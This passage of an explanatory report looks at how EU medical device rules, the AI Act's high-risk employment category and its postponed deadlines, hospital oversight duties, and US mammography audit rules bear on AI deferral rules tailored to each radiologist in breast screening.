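In the EU, Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation requires the certifying body to approve changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. Deferral boundaries set for each radiologist are therefore easiest to defend if the original assessment covered the full range of settings. A hospital that builds its own deferral rule around a purchased AI may take on some of a manufacturer's duties.

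**Monitoring and allocating staff.** Tailoring the deferral rule to each radiologist may bring the tool under a second set of EU requirements. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a law firm that scores its associates on measures such as billing hours and turnaround times, then uses the scores to distribute work. Another example is a scheduler that gives the best-performing workers the most important shifts.

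A rule that measures each radiologist's accuracy and sends cases accordingly looks very similar. The category also covers self-employed people, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), so hiring remote radiologists as contractors wouldn't avoid it. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, including by automatically evaluating their work performance. The guidelines are still a draft, and a vendor could argue that its tool allocates cases between a machine and a person, not between workers. A rule based on the average reader that keeps no individual scores would probably avoid the question.

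According to the National Law Review, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. A reader-specific tool could therefore become subject to the employment rules eight months before the medical ones. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

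The European Commission's *Article 26* will require hospitals to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Before using it, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to check a deferral rule in breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two or three years to appear.

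US federal regulations already require each mammography facility to audit outcomes at least once a year, both for the whole group and for each interpreting physician. These audits give a hospital a legal basis and a routine for collecting some of the data that a reader-specific rule needs, although they don't cover reads of cases that an AI did not defer.
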